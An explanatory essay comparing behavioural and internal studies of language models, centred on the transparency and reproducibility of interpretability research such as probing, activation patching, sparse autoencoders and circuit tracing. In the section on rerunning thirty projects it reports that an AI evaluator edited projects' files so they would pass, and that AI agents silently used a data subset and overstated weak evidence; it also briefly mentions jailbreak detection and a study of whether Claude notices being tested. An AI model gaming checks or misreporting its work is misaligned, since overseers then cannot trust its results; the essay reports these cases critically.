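# Objections to studying neural network internals: transparency and reproducibility compared with behavioural studies

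## What are the two ways of studying a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers. Looking at them does not show why the network answers as it does, so researchers run two kinds of experiment on trained networks. In a behavioural study, the experimenter chooses the inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions from these alone. In an internal study, the experimenter measures or alters the numbers inside the network. Many machine-learning researchers keep to behavioural work, and one complaint against internal work is that other people cannot easily inspect, rerun or confirm its results.

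### What an experimenter can record and change

Most of the networks under dispute are language models, which take in text and give a probability for every possible next piece of it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for people outside the field, describes the steps. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Inside each layer, units called attention heads let one position in the text draw on the vectors at other positions, and a bank of units called neurons does further arithmetic on each position separately. The model then converts the final vector into probabilities.

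A neural network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model receives. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. Pythia-1b, a small model that researchers often use, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 neurons. Anyone who has its weights can record any activation at any layer and position, or overwrite it and let the rest of the computation continue from the new value. This is possible with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's interface, which returns text and sometimes probabilities.

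### Counting correct verbs

English verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys to the cabinet *are* on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, and the nearer noun, "cabinet", doesn't affect it. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this rule to test neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each off before the verb, and trained an LSTM (an older type of network that reads word by word) to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases.

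That figure is less impressive than it looks. A comparison network that saw only the common nouns, and none of the words that give a sentence its structure, still erred in only 4.2% of cases, because most sentences are short and the subject is often right beside the verb. The more informative cases are those where the last noun before the verb has the opposite number from the subject. In these, the full network erred about 6% of the time and the nouns-only network 46.4%. The strength of a behavioural study depends mostly on its choice of sentences and comparisons.

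Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, gave Pythia-1b a stricter version of this test. They used 192 pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject ("The key to the cabinet", "The keys to the cabinet"). The model passes a pair only if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the singular subject and a lower one after the plural. Early in training, the models gave singular verbs a higher probability whatever the subject, so they scored under 2%. They would have scored about 50% if each sentence had been counted separately. The finished Pythia-1b scored 94.8%, and its errors came from sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb.

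So the model's verbs agree in number with their subjects at that rate in sentences built this way. The pattern of errors also suggests that the nearer noun interferes, which is a hint about the process. But the score does not identify which parts of the network are responsible, and several different mechanisms could produce it.

### Reading activations with a probe

An internal study of the same question might begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, worked on BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blanked-out word. They collected its vectors, each 768 numbers long, and trained a probe of the form

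p(singular) = σ(θ·r + b)

where r is the vector, θ is a list of 768 weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For nouns and for visible verbs, the probe recovered grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer. For a blanked-out verb it recovered nothing at the input and nearly everything by the middle layers, which suggests that BERT gathers the information from the rest of the sentence on the way up.

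A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract grammatical number from the activations, but not that BERT does so. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "spurious" if a probe finds it but the model does not rely on it. They also repeat an older concern that a sufficiently complex probe may learn the property on its own, in which case its success is little evidence about the network.

### Changing activations

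The way past this difficulty is to interfere. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used a series of probes to find up to eight directions in BERT's 768-dimensional space that separate singular from plural subjects. They then moved each vector h along those directions:

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

Here each b is one of the eight directions, and each λ measures how far h extends along it. With α = 1 the edit removes the part of h that lies along these directions, and with α = 2 it reverses that part's sign. The effect was largest at α = 5. Before the edit, 91.7% of BERT's verbs were correct. After the edit was applied at the eighth layer to every word, 84.6% were wrong. If accuracy had fallen to about half, the edit might only have erased the information. Because the model instead reliably picked the opposite verb,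 it was using the altered values as a representation of the opposite grammatical number.

To check whether the edit was simply damaging the model, Hao and Linzen also applied it to words that are neither nouns nor verbs. They found no harm to BERT's predictions of those words, while edits along eight random directions made its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, about 53 times worse. Interventions can also improve a model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts an early LSTM experiment in which researchers shifted the activations towards what a probe for grammatical number would classify as correct, and the network's agreement accuracy went up.

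Two simpler interventions need no probe. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces them with the values the same part had on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To apply it to verb agreement, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", overwriting one activation with its saved value, and checks whether the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are". This is repeated for each part of interest. Because the two inputs differ only in the subject's number, a change in the verb suggests that the part deals with number rather than with something the inputs share, such as being in English.

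Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and patching of this kind tests whether it is sufficient to switch it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone, ablating one changes nothing, and if the behaviour needs both, patching one changes nothing. Some models have backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. A part that shows no effect may still matter, so a positive result is safer to rely on.

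### Circuits and features

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit for subject-verb agreement from 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons sit at the subject and respond strongly when it is plural. The head carries their signal to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms.

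They scored it with an "agreement gap", the average logarithm of how many times more likely the right verb is than the wrong one. The intact model's gap is +3.48. Ablating the circuit shrinks the gap to +0.76, so the circuit is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%, necessary. Swapping the circuit's activations for those of the partner sentence moves the gap to −2.29. A complete reversal would be −3.48, so the circuit is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, sufficient. These are high percentages for so few parts. Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the whole mechanism, because another head also carries some of the signal and they chose some of the neurons by hand.

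Single neurons are often awkward units to study because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that attempts to find better units. It is trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a short list of active "features", chosen from a very large set, and then to rebuild the original vector from that list. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on a still smaller Pythia model, with 32 times as many features as there were numbers in the vector. Some features were active on plural nouns, and removing them made the model produce singular verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov concede that it is a matter of human judgement whether an SAE's features are really the network's own units.

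They also found features that mark plural nouns but have no effect on the verb when an experimenter alters them, so only some of the information about number in this small model affects the verb. This distinction separates two kinds of internal study. Representational studies investigate what information the activations carry, which is all a probe can show on its own. Mechanistic studies investigate which parts cause a behaviour, and how, which requires ablation, patching or some other intervention. The philosopher Cameron Yetman similarly points out that a street map carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information to find their way. On his account in *Representation in large language models* (2025), it is enough for an internal state to represent something if it carries information about that thing (the only condition a probe tests), the system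 can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

### Four demands on a study

People who call internal research irreproducible may mean any of four things, and a study can meet one demand and fail another.

*Transparency* is whether others can see the model, data, code and analysis choices behind a result. Hao and Linzen used a model that anyone can download, and they published their code. *Reproducibility* is getting the same result from the same model, data and code. Anyone who ran their code on their data and got 84.6% again would have reproduced the finding. *Replicability* is getting a consistent result from new data, a new run or an independent design. Hao and Linzen partly tested this themselves. They trained their probes on five fresh samples of activations, and they repeated the experiment on 25 further BERTs,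 each trained from a different random start, with similar results. *Generalisation* is whether the finding holds for other kinds of input or other kinds of model. Their evidence for this is limited because all their sentences followed one template, and they warn that other things might influence the verb in ordinary prose.

Replicability also depends on what a researcher claims to have found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 circuits for choosing between "is" and "are", found in five models with varied sets of sentences. Circuits with different connections can be interchangeable in function, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same rerun succeeded if one had claimed to find specific connections and the other a specific function.

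None of the four definitions mentions activations. Readers of a behavioural study may also be unable to see its model, data, scoring code or analysis choices, and its result may not hold for a new set of sentences.

In this field, "transparency" can also mean the ability to see inside a model, as when Solinsky and Pakhomov write that the hidden states of language models are not transparent to humans. The two meanings are independent. A company could examine every activation of a model it never releases, and outsiders could not check its findings. From here on, "transparency" refers only to a property of studies.

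### The same division in the study of minds

Psychologists and neuroscientists divided the study of minds and brains in much the same way long before there were language models. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, trace the behavioural side back to 1868, when Franciscus Donders timed people's responses to different tasks and subtracted one time from another to infer stages of processing that he could not observe. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, want to apply experiments of this type to language models. They compare inspecting a model's internals to neuroscience and note that the relative worth of the two approaches has long been disputed.

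One way to settle the dispute is to say that behavioural and internal studies answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to grammar. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is about what it computes. The claim that it finds the subject, identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then matches the verb is about procedure, and the claim that a given set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural is about parts. Behavioural evidence bears most directly on the first claim, and evidence from circuits on the third. Both kinds of evidence can help test the claim about procedure, and the two sides are most likely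 to disagree there.

An experimenter can read every unit of an open-weight network and reset any of them at will, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain. This difference ought to favour internal work, but complete access does not by itself provide understanding. He et al. cite the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose full wiring diagram did not suffice to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

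## Why do many machine-learning researchers leave the internals alone?

Most people who test a neural network test its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on internal mechanisms, describes this as the default way to assess deep-learning systems. Many researchers who work this way have probably never considered studying the internals. They want to know how accurate or biased a model is, and they can measure that from its outputs. Those who give reasons say that studying the internals is difficult and expensive, or they doubt that the work is useful or that its methods are sound. Reproducibility plays a smaller part than one might expect.

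### Four arguments for studying behaviour

Hagendorff and colleagues, who want to run psychology experiments on language models, list four advantages of studying behaviour directly. Behaviour is what users encounter, so it is what people ultimately care about. Behaviour is also often too complex to predict from what researchers currently know about weights and activations. Many interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters, and behavioural methods work as well on large models as on small ones. Finally, academics can easily apply these methods to closed models.

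Users care about behaviour, but this only determines what a study should explain, not how. Someone who wants to know whether a model will get verbs right in new sentences might still learn something from the circuit that produces the verbs. The point about prediction reflects what was known in 2024 and could become outdated. The arguments about size and closed models are practical and harder to answer.

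Hagendorff and colleagues say that both internal and behavioural studies have value, and they describe poor reproducibility as a risk only for behavioural work. They want researchers who study models' behaviour to take more care, because many findings in psychology failed to replicate and language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

Hagendorff and colleagues also argue, more philosophically, that psychological terms can explain language models even where nobody has found a matching pattern of activations. People explain one another's actions by beliefs and moods in the same way, although no such term corresponds to a particular set of firing neurons. The difficulty is showing that a model has the trait in question. They recommend working out beforehand how a model would behave with the trait and without it, then designing controls that rule out other causes of the same behaviour.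 A behavioural researcher may therefore care a great deal about what happens inside a model but prefer to infer it from behaviour.

The idea of studying machines through their behaviour is older than chatbots. Hagendorff and colleagues cite *Machine behaviour* (2019), in which Rahwan and others argued for borrowing from ethology, the branch of zoology that studies how animals behave. Hagendorff and colleagues think language models can be studied in more ways than animals can, because an experimenter can question them in ordinary language.

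### Access and cost

Much research on language-model behaviour deliberately ignores the models' inner workings. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, attribute this to "complexity, opacity, or lack of open source". Complexity and opacity can also be reasons to look inside a model, because they make it hard to understand from outside. The lack of open weights is a firmer obstacle, because even skilled researchers cannot examine weights they have no access to.

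Even when the weights are available, mechanistic work takes more computing and more of the researchers' time than behavioural testing, and each round of experiments is slower. Barez and colleagues point out that a behavioural test requires only running inputs through the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, so they suit a choice between "is" and "are" much better than a long answer, where the behaviour of interest may emerge over hundreds of tokens.

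A frequently cited example is Google DeepMind's 2023 analysis of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that researchers needed months of intensive effort to find a group of components involved in a single task. Few research groups could devote that much effort to every behaviour they wanted to understand.

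Internal methods differ greatly in the resources they need, however. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute up front, while a linear probe, like the one Lasri and colleagues trained on BERT, takes so little that an AI company could run one continuously on a model in use. The objection about resources therefore applies mainly to mechanistic studies and SAEs.

Outsiders cannot rerun an internal study of a closed model, and even when the weights are available, few people will repeat an analysis that takes months. This makes the results harder to check, but no more likely to be wrong.

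### Has internal work paid off?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that mechanistic interpretability, at least, has failed, and that the failure was predictable. They regard a large neural network as a complex system, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that no small group of parts displays. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They argue that the same holds for AI, since models often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

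Their other theoretical argument is that an advanced model can't be compressed into an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, they argue, a far simpler model could do the same job. They quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary also tends to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

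The compression argument is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against explaining one behaviour. "This program sorts names alphabetically" is true and useful, though it cannot replace the program. Yao and colleagues' small circuit for verb agreement accounts for most of the behaviour they measured, which is real knowledge about Pythia-1b. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly ask about the rest, which may include the exceptions.

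They also write that, over about fifteen years, companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into one technique after another. Each was exciting for a while, they say, but the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They want mechanistic work to continue, but with fewer resources, and more to go to representation engineering, which Hendrycks himself works on. This approach looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with some characteristic, such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

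Representation engineering is still a way of studying internals, because it involves measuring and altering activations, much as Hao and Linzen did with grammatical number. The essay does not argue for looking only at outputs.

#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin by reporting that Google DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority in March 2025. The team's own announcement was narrower. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they were putting less effort into fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "for the moment", but would keep SAEs as a tool and move on to other questions about internals, such as how a model changes between two versions.

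People cite the experiment behind this decision for more than it shows. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so the team tried SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and set aside another 3,850 from different collections. Some of the prompts they set aside contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts in this second set looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

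An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one SAE feature failed to fit even its training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and handled similar prompts well, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

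The SAE lost to another internal method, so the experiment does not support the view that researchers should study only outputs. Smith and colleagues came away more enthusiastic about probes. They add, in the SAE's favour, that it had helped them notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. They removed these differences before the comparison, because otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets.

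In late 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems where researchers can measure progress on a proxy task, a smaller stand-in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's decision, Nanda (2025) gave an example from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers there studied whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, and shifting its activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda is one of the founders of the field. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he now thinks its most ambitious version is "probably dead".

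*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones only when those fail. Its examples are prompting, steering, probing and reading the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Prompting and reading written reasoning are behavioural methods, so this advice from a leading team of interpretability researchers is a large concession to people who have only ever used such methods.

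#### Replies from people who study internals

Some researchers reject usefulness as the test. One reader argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is nearly impossible to predict what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that critics unfairly judge internal and behavioural methods by the same scores, even though internal methods carry extra burdens. The work that survives is then whatever outperformed the competition, which may not be the work that produced understanding. Barez and colleagues also describe a group of researchers who still want a complete causal account of what models compute, even if it takes substantial resources.

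These replies defend the goal of understanding without showing that present methods are reaching it. A sceptic can agree that understanding is valuable in itself and still question whether a list of SAE features provides any. The comparison with Newton is also selective, because many researchers whose work came to nothing could not predict its uses either.

None of this debate is about reproducibility, because another laboratory could train the same sparse autoencoder, find the same features and see the same linear probe outperform them.

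### How many researchers hold these views?

Two surveys of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, give some indication, though neither asked respondents why they avoid internals.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Half of those who took a side agreed that most recent research on building explainable models was "on the wrong track", though respondents had expected only 36% to say so. On a separate item, between 37% and 50% took the same view of research that interprets black-box models, which is closer to the study of internals.

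That result is less damning than it sounds, because these researchers were critical of NLP research in general. In the same survey, 67% agreed that most of it was of dubious scientific value, and 88% thought the field paid too much attention to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and the most common behavioural method. Some respondents also objected to the phrase "on the wrong track", which could mean asking the wrong question or giving the wrong answer to a good one.

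Two years later, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, surveyed 138 people about "interpretability and analysis" research and found much more favourable views. All but five considered it important, although 61% did not work on it themselves. Among those who did not, 60% said it had given them ideas for research. Most respondents believed that NLP's progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, though not impossible. They thought it least valuable for engineering large language models, where 31% considered it unimportant.

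Mosbach and colleagues also traced citations among 185,384 papers. They estimated that most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from other subfields. A random interpretability or analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper. The subfield had less influence on the most prominent work. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside it, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability or analysis paper, although papers like these tend to cite such research in passing.

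The survey results may hide objections to internal study, because Mosbach and colleagues defined their subject as research into "the behavior or inner workings" of language systems. Someone who admires the verb tests of Linzen and colleagues but considers circuits a waste of time could consistently have answered that interpretability and analysis is important. The team also recruited volunteers through mailing lists, social media and their own networks, and 41% of the respondents were doctoral students.

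Both surveys came before the disappointing SAE results of 2025 and Google DeepMind's change of direction, so opinions may have shifted since. The number of people who study internals has grown. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had gone from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Without a count of everyone else in the field, this does not show what share still leaves internals alone.

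### Doubts about method

Mosbach and colleagues were surprised to find that people who worked on interpretability and analysis rated its effect on progress lower than people who did not. They suggest that insiders may know the work better. Insiders may also be judging the average paper, while outsiders have read only the famous ones. When the researchers asked survey participants what the subfield lacked, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified understanding, and 10% mentioned the absence of agreement on which methods are reliable.

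Hendrycks and Hiscott's history of failures includes several kinds of methodological problem. One involves saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed. Anyone who reran the code would get the same map, but it had little to do with what the network had learned.

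Their example from BERT is a failure of replicability. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a clear pattern, but with a different set of sentences the same neuron seemed to respond to something else. The Chinchilla study had a problem with generalisation, because the components the team had found performed less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. None of these cases was a failure of reproducibility.

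Weak comparisons can also mislead researchers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found sparse autoencoders (SAEs) promising for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but then got similar results with simpler tools. They do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how SAEs repeatedly looked better until they tried hard to find a strong alternative, and then the advantage vanished. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the admission more credible. Someone who saw only their early results could have reproduced all of them and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

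The explicit demand for reproducibility comes from within the field. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce, and they complain that researchers often accept a method because its results look plausible. People who stay away mostly give other reasons, such as that the work is slow and that a simple probe beats an SAE at detecting harmful requests. Making the results reproducible would not solve either problem. Closed weights are the exception, because they keep outsiders from studying a model's internals or checking the work of those who can.

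## Can other people inspect and rerun a study of internals?

In principle, experiments on the inside of a neural network are among the easiest in any science to repeat. Chris Olah, who helped found the study of circuits, argued this in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note on why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons, for a limited time, and the recordings are noisy. The neurons also change, and eventually the animal dies or the human subject leaves. A researcher who has a network's weights can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and can return later to the same neurons, unchanged.

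Different researchers can also work on the same network. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting cell in someone else's animal cannot examine that cell, because no two brains share a neuron. Olah and his collaborators all studied one version of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and all knew unit 4c:447 as a car detector. Olah could recognise by eye which neurons a colleague at another institution had used in a Twitter post.

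Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers' observations of neural networks are "exactly precise" and their experiments "perfectly reproducible". Their reason is that a neural network is a deterministic mathematical function, so the same weights and input always give the same activations.

This is right about the network, but a published result depends on more than the network. Hao and Linzen's finding that BERT got 84.6% of its verbs wrong after an edit depended on BERT's weights, a set of sentences, trained probes, a choice of layer, a value of α and a program that counted the errors. Researchers can reproduce the figure if they have all of these, but they have to guess any that are missing. The argument doesn't favour internal work over behavioural work on the same model either, because an open-weight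 network with fixed settings also gives the same output for the same input.

### What a rerun needs

Outsiders can't rerun a study of a model with closed weights, and they can face obstacles even when the weights are open. The researchers may not release the scripts for some of their experiments, or something they trained to study the model, such as an SAE. They may not say how they chose their examples. Software libraries also change, so code that once ran may later fail because a function has been renamed or a package no longer installs.

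Hardware is a problem mainly for training SAEs and similar networks, which requires a large supply of activations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at several laboratories report in a 2025 review of circuit research that the activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens of text. Most researchers have to use a small store of activations that they repeatedly empty and refill. The network being trained can also be too large for one graphics processor.

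### Rerunning thirty projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined the code, data and written accounts of 30 mechanistic projects to find out how often results about internals hold up when a study is rerun. Only ten were by people, all of them published, including a well-known study of where GPT models store facts. AI agents produced the other twenty. For ten of these, the agent was given a hypothesis from an existing paper to test, and for the rest it was given an open question, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

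The team built an automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. It answered yes-or-no checklists on three subjects:

- *Coherence:* whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the report justifies its choices and gives error bars or something similar.
- *Reproducibility:* whether the code runs and computes what its description states, whether the software environment can be restored, and whether a fresh session of the AI, with no access to the original report, reaches the same conclusions and gets figures within 5% of the originals.
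- *Generalisability:* whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one new piece of data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

The evaluator checked each project three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed all three times. By this standard, over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

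AI agents wrote two thirds of the sample, so these figures are not failure rates for published research. The standard is also strict. One failed item in one of three runs counted as a failure, and the reproducibility list includes items that have little effect on whether anyone can get the result again, such as whether one block of code duplicates another. On that item, the evaluator agreed with human experts only 30–40% of the time. Many of the other failures were programming errors, which the AI agents had often fixed a few blocks later.

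The human-written projects did only slightly better on average, passing 78.9% of the checks, compared with 75.0% for the AI-written tests of known hypotheses and 75.7% for the AI-written answers to open questions. More than 90% of the 30 projects, meaning at least 28, had a reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human-written projects must have had one. People were much better at reporting uncertainty. Six of their ten projects passed that check, compared with none of the twenty AI-written ones.

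Some of the failures are much more serious than others. One human-written project, on removing concepts from language models, reported an analysis with probes and a test of resistance to attacks, but its published files contained no code for either. Another, on how models keep track of what characters in a story believe, included a notebook that would not open because its file lacked a closing bracket. Anyone could add the bracket in a minute, but an outsider would have to write the missing attack test from scratch and could not be sure it matched the original.

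An AI agent looked for the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms and reported a correlation score of 0.66 for it. An evaluator reran the study three times and found a largely similar circuit each time, but got a score of 0.72. The evaluator had followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset, while the agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not report this. A reader of the report could not have known about the omission, and the human expert who checked the project did not notice it. The omission was hardly self-serving, since the whole dataset gave a slightly better score.

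Rerunning a study's code does not catch every fault. In another project, an AI agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although its own test showed the circuit keeping −4.2% of the model's performance. A rerun might well produce −4.2% again, and the agent's conclusion would still be wrong.

The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of items, found 67 of the 87 failures that they found, and raised 51 that they had missed. However, there were only three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper, and only one checked each project. In early runs the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, and the team had to restrict its access. Its individual verdicts therefore call for caution, but the comparison between reading and running is more robust. When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, or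 let it see only the final report, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. The experts needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human-written project, which is more than many peer reviewers will spend running someone else's code.

### Circuit tracing on a closed model

Even a willing reviewer cannot make such a check when a model's weights are closed. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. They developed it on an 18-layer language model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic does not release.

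The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, and a cross-layer transcoder also predicts the output of the neurons in every later layer. The researchers then run a prompt with the transcoder in place of the neurons and calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the predicted word. They draw these contributions as arrows between nodes in an attribution graph and remove the weak ones. The graph also includes "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder didn't predict. The graph is a hypothesis about the model, which the researchers test by altering features and checking whether the output changes as expected.

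The companion paper used this method in ten investigations of Haiku, including studies of how it reasons in several steps and plans ahead. Outsiders could read the graphs but could not record the model's activations, so strictly speaking, only Anthropic could reproduce the work.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models, at first Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote it with Decode Research. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, let people make graphs in a browser without their own hardware. By August, visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs and could also alter features on the site and use a third model, Qwen3-4B (Lin, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*,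 2025).

#### What outside groups could repeat

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, each wrote its own version of the method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these versions and the public library have reproduced many of the original findings, including multi-step reasoning. Given the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2b activates features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

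The review also reports several limitations. The small models often behave less interestingly than Haiku, so there is less to find in them. In many cases, error nodes made up so much of the graph that the researchers could not trace the important steps. An extension of the method that accounts for attention heads had not yet been repeated on an open model, although Neuronpedia (2026) has since listed a tool from another group, OpenMOSS, that includes attention. Several of the review's authors work at Anthropic and helped to invent circuit tracing, so its favourable summary is not wholly independent.

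Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small, an old open-weight model with 12 layers. It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used other methods to find part of the mechanism in the same model. Some of its neurons raise the probability of years later than the starting year and lower that of earlier ones. Goodfire could therefore check its graph against an existing answer, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Haiku.

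The company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of text. It wrote its own code to construct and prune the graph, and used Anthropic's open-source tools to display it. The transcoder was about as accurate as those in the original paper. The graph contained features for larger numbers, but they differed somewhat from what Hanna and colleagues had described. One of the most influential promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another was active only when the starting year ended in a number from 6 to 14. Other features responded to whether a number was odd or even, which doesn't help determine whether it is larger.

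Goodfire considers this a successful replication that hints at differences in how transcoders divide up a computation. That seems fair, though the evidence for those differences is only tentative. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, so some of the disagreement may come from the procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the very specific features arise because transcoders are trained to use as few features as possible. If they are right, another laboratory could repeat Goodfire's analysis, find the same features, and learn more about transcoders than about GPT-2.

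These efforts show that other people can carry out circuit tracing and that it gives broadly sensible results on several small models, but they do not test any particular claim about Haiku. A reader who accepts the claims about Haiku is relying partly on Anthropic's account of its own experiments and partly on the method's record on other models.

#### The global workspace paper

Anthropic's later work raises the same difficulty. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, borrows a neuroscience theory about the small part of brain activity that a person can report and reason with. The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to identify a set of internal patterns in Claude that they call the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, when the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall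 the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

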